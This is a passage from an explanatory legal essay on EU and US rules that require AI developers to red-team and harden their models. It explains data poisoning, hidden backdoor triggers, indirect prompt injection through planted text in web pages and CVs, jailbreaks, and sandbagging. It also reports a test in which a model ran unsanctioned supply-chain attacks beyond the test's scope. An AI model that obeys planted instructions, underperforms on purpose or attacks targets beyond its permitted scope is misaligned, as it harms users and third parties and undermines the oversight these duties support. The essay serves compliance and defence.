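# Legal duties on AI developers to test and harden their models against attack

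## Why would a law require AI developers to attack their own models?

A duty to test and harden an AI model requires its developer to look for ways people could make the model misbehave, and to act on what it finds. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI products on the European market. California, New York and Illinois have adopted their own laws on the most powerful models. The requirements of these laws are quite different, but all rest on the premise that many weaknesses of a model come to light only when someone tries to exploit them, so the developer should try before others do.

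### How people make models misbehave

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Its developer gives it many examples, such as labelled pictures or pages of text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are right often enough. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms and attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that because models are statistical and depend on data, they can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. The guide is voluntary and disclaims any effect as a legal requirement or defence, but its vocabulary is a useful starting point.

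An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. For instance, an image model can misclassify a slightly altered picture of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The alteration may be too small for a person to notice.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips material into the training data. Suppose volunteers send in pictures for a model that names animals, and one of them adds a small white square to some of the cat pictures and labels them as dogs. The finished model may name animals correctly for years and still answer "dog" whenever a picture contains the white square. Ordinary testing will miss the flaw unless a tester happens to use the square. In October 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that poisoning may be easier than researchers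 had believed.

The other two attacks mostly concern language models, the kind behind chatbots. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to work on as a single run of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. Prompt injection exploits this. Someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. For example, a recipe page might contain an invisible line asking for a joke about turnips at the end of any summary, and the model would add the joke when a user asks it to summarize the page. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the instruction.

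A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a pupil jailbreaks a homework tutor that should only give hints by finding a wording that makes it print the solution. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may be someone who has never used the product. This difference matters when deciding who caused a harm.

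### What a red-team exercise consists of

The AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing", which means attacking a model to find and fix its weaknesses. Practitioners more often call it red-teaming, after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The developer decides what counts as a failure (for example, the tutor prints a solution) and gives the red team access to the model. The team attacks the model and logs each attempt and the model's response. Someone judges which attempts succeeded. The developer then retrains the model or adds a filter, and the team attacks again, because a fix that blocks one wording may still let a similar one through.

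Red-teamers adapt their attacks to the model's responses, whereas simpler tests run through a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. Red-teamers use misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The article also reports that Anthropic objects to the simpler tests because a model may answer a single harmful question properly but comply later, after the user has gradually changed the context. Google DeepMind combines specialist human teams with automated evaluations. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack technique that generates "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

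Outsiders take part in some of this work. AISI, for example, passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back. But most testing happens inside the firms that build the models, as Business Standard notes, so the people who decide how hard to attack a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Why the problem is awkward for law

A law can require that a ladder bear a certain weight because engineers know how ladders fail. An AI model's safeguards can fail in ways that nobody foresaw, so a statute that tried to list the failures would be incomplete from the day it took effect. The failures are hard to foresee because developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it. A tutoring model's refusal to hand over solutions, for example, is a tendency produced by training, so an inspector can't check it by reading a line of code. The refusal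 may be firm for requests that resemble those in the training data and weak for others. Developers add further layers, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), but these are generally produced by training too.

Testers face the same difficulty. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity test inside a simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the test. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed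 local parts were in scope, completed attacks still occurred occasionally.

Nobody had tricked the model into this, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such activity, so the figures don't measure how well safeguards withstand an attacker. They are relevant to whether testers can foresee failures. AISI knew what to look for because other models had already done similar things in real incidents, but finding failures that no earlier model has shown remains, in the institute's words, "an urgent and open technical question".

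The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also found vulnerabilities in every system, but some were much harder to exploit. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. A law that treated every successful jailbreak as a violation would probably put every leading developer in breach, and would give them no credit for making their models harder to jailbreak.

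Many developers already test their models, partly because a notorious jailbreak can drive customers away. But the people harmed by a misused model are often not customers, buyers cannot easily see how much effort a developer put into security, and thorough testing can delay a release. Models also differ in how well they resist attack. When the non-profit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke two for under 300 dollars each and failed to break the other two. FAR.AI drew up a minimum standard from defences that developers already use in their products, which suggests that at least part of the gap reflects developers' choices rather than the limits of the science. A legal duty would make the most difference to developers that would otherwise skip testing and hardening, or drop them when a rival is close behind.

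### Three kinds of duty

Since legislators cannot list the failures, they have to attach the obligation to something else. They have found three things to attach it to.

- A law can require the product to reach a level of resilience. Article 15 of the AI Act does so for high-risk systems, those which the Act subjects to product requirements because of their use: the maker of a program that ranks job applicants must build it to withstand attempts to rig the ranking.
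- A law can require the developer to test and document. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models must attack its own model and keep a record of having done so.
- A law can require the developer to publish a plan and follow it, which is the main approach of the American state laws. A developer whose published plan has outside experts red-team every new model before release must then actually bring them in.

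Whether a successful attack proves a breach depends on which duty the law imposes. Suppose, for simplicity, that one law imposed all three duties on the maker of the program that ranks job applicants. An applicant hides a line in her CV asking for first place, the program ranks her first, and a better candidate loses the job. The maker may have failed to reach the required level, since the program should perhaps have withstood the manipulation, but Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, not perfection. The maker has still met the duty to test if it attacked the program thoroughly before release and kept the records, even though this attack succeeded. It has also kept its plan if the plan promised two rounds of red-teaming and it ran two.

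Conversely, a maker that releases the program without any testing breaks the duty to test even if no applicant ever tries to cheat.

Each approach is open to criticism. Requiring a level of resilience most directly addresses what the public cares about, but an authority can enforce it only with an accepted way to measure resilience, and counting successful attacks is harder than it sounds. Testing and record-keeping duties are easier to verify, but they can also more easily become mere paperwork. A duty to follow its own plan lets the developer decide much of what the plan promises, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise little.

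### Who answers for what

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to systems and Article 55 to models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the working product around it, including its interface, filters and connections to other software and data. A recital of the Act calls the model an essential component of a system, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find no clear legal line between the two. They also point out that machine-learning research mostly studies models, while Article 15 requires the entire system to comply, so a laboratory result for a model does not automatically hold for the system. A filter elsewhere in the system may block output that a weak model should not have produced, but a model that did well in the laboratory becomes a more attractive target once someone connects it to a mailbox that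 receives messages from strangers.

The developer (the "provider" in the AI Act) builds a model or system and supplies it. The deployer uses a system in its own work. In the example, the software firm is the developer, and the employer that screens applicants with the program is the deployer. A third company may be involved if the software firm built its system on a language model licensed from another company. Duties to attack and harden models fall mainly on developers, which makes sense because an employer generally cannot retrain a model, although the employer is the one that sees the odd rankings.

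A developer that breaks a rule may face a regulatory penalty, damages, or both. A regulatory penalty is typically a fine paid to the state. An authority imposes it or asks a court to, often without having to show that anyone was harmed. Damages compensate an injured person, who ordinarily has to prove the injury and its cause. So a developer can be fined for skipping its tests even if nothing went wrong. And even if it followed every regulatory rule, the candidate who lost the job may still bring a claim.

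The success of such a claim depends partly on the basis of liability. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The candidate would have to show that a careful software firm would have guarded against hidden text in a CV. The firm's test records could become the most important evidence for either side, because they might show that the firm was diligent or that it knew of the weakness and released the program anyway. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The usual case is a defective product, where the injured person must prove the defect and that it caused the harm. Not every legal system would treat software as a product or a lost job as harm that qualifies, but where strict liability applies, a firm cannot escape it merely by proving that it tested with care.

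## What must high-risk AI systems withstand under the EU AI Act?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls "providers", to ensure that high-risk AI systems can withstand both accidents and attacks. It doesn't specify how many attacks a system must survive. Providers have to read it together with Articles 8 and 9 to determine how much resilience is enough, and those articles limit the duty to far less than invulnerability.

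An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives sifting CVs as an example of a high-risk purpose.

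The same article, a commentary on the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, explains that a company can become a provider without developing anything. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The chatbot's original supplier must then help, for instance by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the supplier has no such duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and the employer may then have to harden a product it barely understands.

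### When the duty begins

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk requirements for uses in Annex III, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and the requirements for products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

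The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 8, 9 or 15, but it changed which systems Article 15 applies to. Machinery is no longer directly subject to it, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules in time for August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

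Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to a recital, a single unit on the market before the starting date is enough for later units of the same design to be treated the same way. A firm that lawfully sells the first copy of its CV-screening program in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting Article 15.

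This could discourage hardening. If a firm rebuilds its program to stop a new kind of attack, the rebuild might count as a significant change and bring the program under the full set of duties, while a competitor that leaves a weak design alone stays exempt from them. A small security patch would presumably not count as a significant change.

### An "appropriate level"

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". The Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistently". Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean low variance, so that a system's measured robustness changes little from month to month. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that how much is tolerable depends on context.

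Consistent performance is harder to promise against attackers than against accidents. A filter that catches manipulated CVs in January may miss them in June because applicants have learned a new trick, even if the software hasn't changed. If the phrase "throughout their lifecycle" is to have any effect on cybersecurity, a provider has to keep testing after release.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Cybersecurity is covered only if it counts among "any other relevant performance metrics". Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. An accuracy figure alone reveals little about resistance to attack, since a CV-screening program may match experienced recruiters' judgments on nearly every honest CV and still follow instructions that an applicant has planted in a CV.

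The qualities in paragraph 1 can also conflict. Nolte and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust necessarily makes it less accurate. The conflict can also arise in the system as a whole. A filter strict enough to reject every suspicious CV would also reject some honest ones with an odd layout. Article 9(4) calls for an "appropriate balance" between the measures the provider takes to meet the different requirements.

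### Accidents and attackers

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. A special rule covers systems that keep learning after release, because their biased outputs can affect the data they later learn from. For example, if recruiters mostly hire from a program's top ten candidates and the program learns from who was hired, it will end up learning from its own rankings.

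Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

Engineers can misread "robustness" in the Act because machine-learning research uses the word for two different problems. Non-adversarial robustness concerns unintended changes, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine producing slightly different images. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has tampered with, known as adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues map non-adversarial robustness onto the legal term "robustness" in Article 15(4) and adversarial robustness onto "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5).

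The drafting history supports this mapping. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines that put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act put resilience to attack under cybersecurity instead. One recital of the final Act still uses the older terms, which Nolte and colleagues think are a leftover.

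The two paragraphs also set different standards. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues infer that the law is slightly stricter about accidents, and suggest this is because errors and faults are mainly within the provider's control, while attacks by outsiders are not. The Act gives no explanation. Their reason is plausible for a fault in the provider's own code, but less so for accidents that start with a user or another company's software.

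The difference may matter little in practice, because the same weakness can cause both kinds of failure. Suppose an applicant downloads a CV template whose designer left the words "put your best candidate quality first" in white text at the top. The applicant never sees them, but the program treats them as an instruction and ranks her first. Nobody intended this, so Article 15(4) applies, and the program should have been as resilient as possible. If another applicant types a similar line on purpose, the lower standard in Article 15(5) applies. A provider that has properly protected the program against the accident will also have protected it against much of the attack.

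### The attacks on the list

The last part of Article 15(5) concerns vulnerabilities specific to AI. The plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which is not legally binding, mentions only measures to prevent attacks. The binding text is broader and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. It then lists what the measures should address. Applied to the CV program, the list looks like this:

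- Data poisoning manipulates the training data. Someone with access to the records of past hires marks every member of an obscure chess club as an excellent employee, and the program learns to favour the club.
- Model poisoning manipulates pre-trained components. The software firm builds its program on a free language model, and whoever published that model had trained a hidden preference into it.
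- Adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion, are "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The CV with a hidden line asking for first place belongs here.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information about the training data or the model. A user coaxes the program into revealing details of earlier applicants.
- "Model flaws" close the list, and the Act does not explain the term.

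The Act's list doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, but Nolte and colleagues read it as non-exhaustive. The hidden line in the CV is a prompt injection. It also meets the Act's description of an adversarial example if ranking the applicant first is a mistake, which the provider would struggle to deny.

The list also includes "model flaws", a term whose meaning is unclear. In ordinary software, a flaw usually means a bug, an error that a programmer made. The attacks listed before "model flaws" instead exploit the normal properties of a model that works as it should. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart for the term in machine learning and propose reading it as flaws that make it possible to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. On that reading, a language model's inability to separate instructions from the material it processes could be a model flaw. If the term means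 only bugs, it adds little to what any careful software firm would already fix.

Nolte and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to tell whether a vulnerability is specific to AI. The provider imagines replacing the AI model with a program that follows rules written by people, and considers whether the vulnerability would disappear. The hidden instruction exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because a simple program that counts keywords would not act on the instruction. But if the applicant hides the word "Python" two hundred times in white text, the trick would also work on the keyword counter, so it exploits an ordinary system vulnerability. The general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) still covers that vulnerability, but the list of AI-specific measures does not.

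To prevent the attack, the software firm could convert each CV into an image so that the program reads only what a person would see. To detect it, the program could compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. A recruiter could respond by checking flagged CVs before anyone is rejected. The firm could resolve the problem by fixing the weakness and having the employer rank the affected applicants again. To control for attacks that still get through, the program could score each CV separately, so that one applicant's hidden line cannot change another's score.

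No single component has to provide all of the system's protection. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component separately, including the training data, the pre-trained parts, the model and its inputs, and then combine the results to judge the whole system. They acknowledge that components can depend on one another, so judging the whole system takes more than adding up the separate results. For example, a filter and a model that each stop most attacks may fail on the same ones.

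The recruiter's check is an organisational measure. Article 15(4) requires organisational measures against accidents, but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions against attacks. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both kinds of measure. Critics objected to the omission while the Act was being negotiated. Nolte and colleagues find no stated reason for it and leave open whether the concept of cybersecurity already includes organisational measures or providers are free to do without them.

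Article 26(1) narrows this gap by requiring deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the software firm instructs employers to have a person review flagged CVs, employers must arrange that review. But this protects applicants only if the firm gives such an instruction, and it does not cover the firm's own organisation, such as which of its staff may alter the training data.

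### How much resilience is enough?

Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law cannot require complete resistance, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. The Act allows for this. Article 15(5) requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and two other articles limit the duty further.

The first is Article 8(1), under which the requirements for a system depend on its intended purpose and on "the generally acknowledged state of the art", according to the European Commission's *Article 8* page. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the state of the art as what competent peers would do now. A regulator should not expect what is not yet possible, but a provider that ignores an obvious and established defence would probably be in breach.

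If most makers of CV software compare the file's text with the visible page, a firm that does neither this nor anything equally good will struggle to argue that its program is appropriately secure. If an applicant succeeds with an undocumented trick, that does not by itself prove a breach. The firm's position changes once it learns of the trick, because risk management under Article 9 is a continuous process. As Teichmann points out, the amount of risk that a provider may leave in place also shrinks as defences improve.

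The word "generally" is open to interpretation. A defence that most competitors use is probably "generally acknowledged" and one that appears in a single research paper hardly is, but many defences lie somewhere in between. Few firms publish what they do, so a provider may not know what its peers consider normal.

The second limit is Article 9(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. It allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures, as long as that risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Mitigation measures are for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, and deployers must get information and, where appropriate, training. If the software firm could have fixed the hidden-text weakness in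 its program, it cannot leave the weakness in place and merely warn employers about it.

The meaning of "technically feasible" is open to dispute. Teichmann reads Article 9(5) in line with the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider may stop when reducing a risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth. That would be a sensible limit, but Article 9(5) doesn't mention cost, and a fix can be technically feasible yet prohibitively expensive. The word "appropriate" in Article 15 and the reference to balance in Article 9(4) support Teichmann's reading but don't settle the question.

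Before the Act was final, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that the approach in the Commission's proposal was unworkable, and called for amendments to add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The adopted text still relies on a judgement that the risk is "acceptable". The relevant sentence doesn't specify who makes that judgement, but initially it will be the provider.

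According to Nolte and colleagues, the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer that hires a weaker candidate because of a rigged CV loses money, but financial loss is not in itself one of these risks. The rejected candidate has a better argument that the Act covers the harm, especially if the manipulation or the defence against it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. For example, a filter meant to catch rigged CVs could discriminate against disabled applicants if it wrongly flags CVs written with the help of screen-reader software.

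### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

Article 15(5) protects against "unauthorised third parties", and it is not obvious that the applicant with the hidden line is one.

On a narrow reading, a job applicant who hides a line in her CV is not an "unauthorised" party under Article 15(5). In everyday usage, an unauthorised person is someone who gets into a system without permission, such as a thief with a stolen password. Article 15(5) applies the word to the party, not the attempt, and the employer invited her to submit a CV, which she did through the same upload form as everyone else. Her hidden line may be dishonest, but the employer can deal with dishonest applicants in the usual way.

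On a broad reading, she is a third party because she is neither the provider nor the deployer, and she is unauthorised because she had permission to submit a CV but not to alter the ranking. This reading fits the rest of Article 15(5) better, because the list there includes inputs designed to cause a mistake, and these usually arrive through a channel that is open to the attacker. For example, someone can make a car misread a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign, without breaking into the car. If permission to supply an input took a person outside Article 15(5), the duty to guard against adversarial examples would cover little.

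A user who jailbreaks a system is a harder case. Suppose the CV program has a safeguard against estimating applicants' ages, and the employer's recruiter finds a wording that makes it rank them from youngest to oldest. He has a licence and a password, and he uses the program as part of his job.

Someone who acts for the deployer is hardly a "third party" on the narrow reading, and the deployer has its own duty to follow the instructions for use. The Act's wording elsewhere offers some support for this reading. A recital on the most capable general-purpose models, which fall under Article 55, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats. Article 15(5) has no such phrase, so perhaps its drafters had outsiders in mind.

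On the broad reading, everyone outside the software firm that provides the system is a third party, and the recruiter's authority ends where the permitted uses end. He has therefore exploited a vulnerability to alter the program's output, as the paragraph describes. Nolte and colleagues give this reading some support by placing jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. At one point they also paraphrase the provision as concerning "malicious" third parties, which would shift the focus from permission to intent. But they don't define "third party", and the recruiter's case depends on that definition.

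If the narrow reading prevails, neither paragraph covers the recruiter's jailbreak. Article 15(4) covers unintended errors, but the jailbreak is deliberate, and Article 15(5) does not apply because the recruiter is not an unauthorised third party. The provider would still have to consider the jailbreak under Article 9(2)(b), which extends risk management to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a jailbreak when people openly trade them.

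The choice of reading still matters because the misuse route may demand less. Teichmann cites a recital under which providers need not give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although the Act encourages them to consider it. He thinks they should at least document such scenarios, warn about them, and add some mitigation such as input checks. Under Article 15(5), by contrast, the system itself must be resilient. A provider that responds to a known jailbreak mainly with a warning in the manual might comply under the narrow reading but not under the broad one.

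### Other ways to show compliance

A provider can sometimes show that it meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, including much ordinary software. Under Article 12 of that act, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. In 2026, the European Union repeated this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make the link easier to find.

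The words "in so far as" limit the presumption of compliance to the requirements the declaration covers. If the CV program's declaration covered only password storage and software updates, it would not help with hidden instructions. Article 42(3) lacks this wording and simply deems the system compliant, but it applies only when the conditions of Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act are met, and a recital states that the relationship between the two laws should stay as it was.

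Article 42(2) offers a similar route through certification under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. A certificate or statement of conformity counts towards Article 15, again only for the requirements it covers. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act's concept of cybersecurity covers both accidental and deliberate causes of harm, while the AI Act assigns accidents to robustness. A certifier could therefore test a system against both, but the provider could use only the results on attacks to show compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

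Harmonised standards will provide another way to show compliance, and a draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was open for public enquiry in May 2026. For now, a firm with a certificate covering every attack listed in Article 15(5) would still have to show separately that its program is accurate, and that a line left in a CV template by mistake will not move an applicant to the top of the ranking.

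## What must providers of the most capable general-purpose models test in the EU?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models by attacking them, record the results and reduce the largest risks. General-purpose models, of which language models are the best known, can do many different tasks and serve as the core of many products. Article 55 already applies, but no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

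### Which models Article 55 covers

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The European Commission summarises systemic risks more broadly, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

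That definition is hard to apply to a model still in training, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official text of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A computing cluster performing a billion billion of these per second would reach the threshold in about 116 days.

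Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A company that trains inefficiently on poor data may pass the threshold with a mediocre model. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that, under Article 52, the company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

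The duties fall on the provider that places the model on the market. A company that adapts another firm's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Building the CV-screening program on a licensed language model would therefore not usually bring its maker under Article 55.

New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The amending law that postponed the high-risk rules left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

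### What Article 55 demands

Article 55(1), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, imposes four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
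- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
- It must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Recital 114, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the evaluations should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market.

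A provider must look for attacks that relate to systemic risks, not for every way to make the model misbehave. For example, Article 55 probably doesn't require a provider to test whether users can jailbreak its chatbot into writing insults that might embarrass the company.

Some other rules on jailbreaks apply whether or not a risk is systemic. From 2 December 2026, the EU's amending law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because their providers have not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. According to a recital, those measures must take into account foreseeable ways of circumventing them that don't require significant technical modification. The developer of an image generator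 may therefore have to harden it against common jailbreaks even if the underlying model is too small for Article 55 to apply.

Article 55 has no counterpart to the duty in Article 15(4) to guard against accidents. Suppose a language model gives worse medical answers whenever a user misspells a drug's name. In a high-risk medical device, that would be a robustness problem under Article 15(4). Under Article 55, it matters only if it contributes to a systemic risk. One possible reason is that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose against which to judge its errors.

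Recital 115 of the Act lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity protection should consider, alongside leaks, cyberattacks and theft of the model. Recitals are not binding, but they guide interpretation, and this one suggests that resistance to jailbreaks is part of the "adequate" cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. Article 55 also lacks the phrase "unauthorised third parties", which causes so much difficulty in Article 15(5), so a paying customer who jailbreaks a model matters under Article 55 as much as an intruder does.

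Article 55 does not specify how hard the provider must attack its model, how well the model must withstand those attacks, or when the provider should withhold it from release. The code of practice is meant to answer these questions.

### The code and an invented model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55. That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), sets out ten commitments for providers that sign ("signatories").

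Before release, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process.

Suppose a company has trained a language model called Tern with 3 × 10^25 operations. Without safeguards, Tern's knowledge of biology could help a person with modest training towards a biological weapon. The company considers that risk unacceptable, so it has added a filter that blocks requests and answers about weapons. The company's case for releasing Tern depends on this filter.

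The company cannot leave biological weapons out of its assessment. The code specifies four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each risk, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen. One of Tern's scenarios involves a lone biology graduate with an ordinary paid account, and another a small group that can afford to hire a skilled programmer.

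The company also needs a safety framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits such risks. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release. Measure 4.1 requires the framework to define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company might define them like this:

| Tier | What the model can do without safeguards | What the company requires before release |
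|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers little beyond a textbook | Ordinary refusals |
| 2 | Gives a person with modest training substantial help towards a weapon | A filter that withstands skilled attackers |
| 3 | Helps experts to create new kinds of weapon | No general release |

The code requires the company to justify its tiers but doesn't set the thresholds between them. A rival could set a higher threshold for tier 2, place a model just like Tern in tier 1, and release it with much weaker safeguards. The rival would still have to explain this choice to the regulator, the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework.

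### Testing what the model can do

The company must first find out which tier Tern belongs to. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed list of questions isn't enough.

Signatories to the code must do adversarial testing, even though Measure 3.2 mentions "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" only as examples of suitable methods, alongside others such as question sets and simulations. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and another part of the code requires tests of safeguards under attack.

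Another listed method is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do something. The company could ask one group of volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory task with Tern's help and another to plan it with only a search engine. If the first group does much better, Tern probably gives real help with comparable tasks. The harmless task stands in for the dangerous one, so the result is informative only to the extent that the two are similar. The code addresses this problem by requiring "external validity", meaning that results should be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluations must also be reproducible and free of methodological flaws.

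A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. Tern might fail a hard question because the tester worded it badly, gave it too little time or didn't let it use a calculator. It might also underperform deliberately because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art "elicitation", technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. Testers may rephrase their requests, connect the model to other software or train it further.

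Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the relevant scenario. If the group in Tern's second scenario could hire a programmer to connect Tern to laboratory software, the company's testers must be able to do the same. They must also test Tern in the settings where the company expects people to use it. If the company plans to sell a version that can search scientific databases, testing only the plain chatbot would not be enough.

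The minimum depends on which attackers appear in the company's own scenarios. If the only attacker were a lone graduate, the company's testers would have to do much less under the same rule. The code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so leaving out an obvious kind of attacker would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether the scenarios must include, for example, a well-funded criminal organisation.

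### Testing whether the filter holds

If the tests put Tern in tier 2, the company has to show that the filter works against people trying to get past it.

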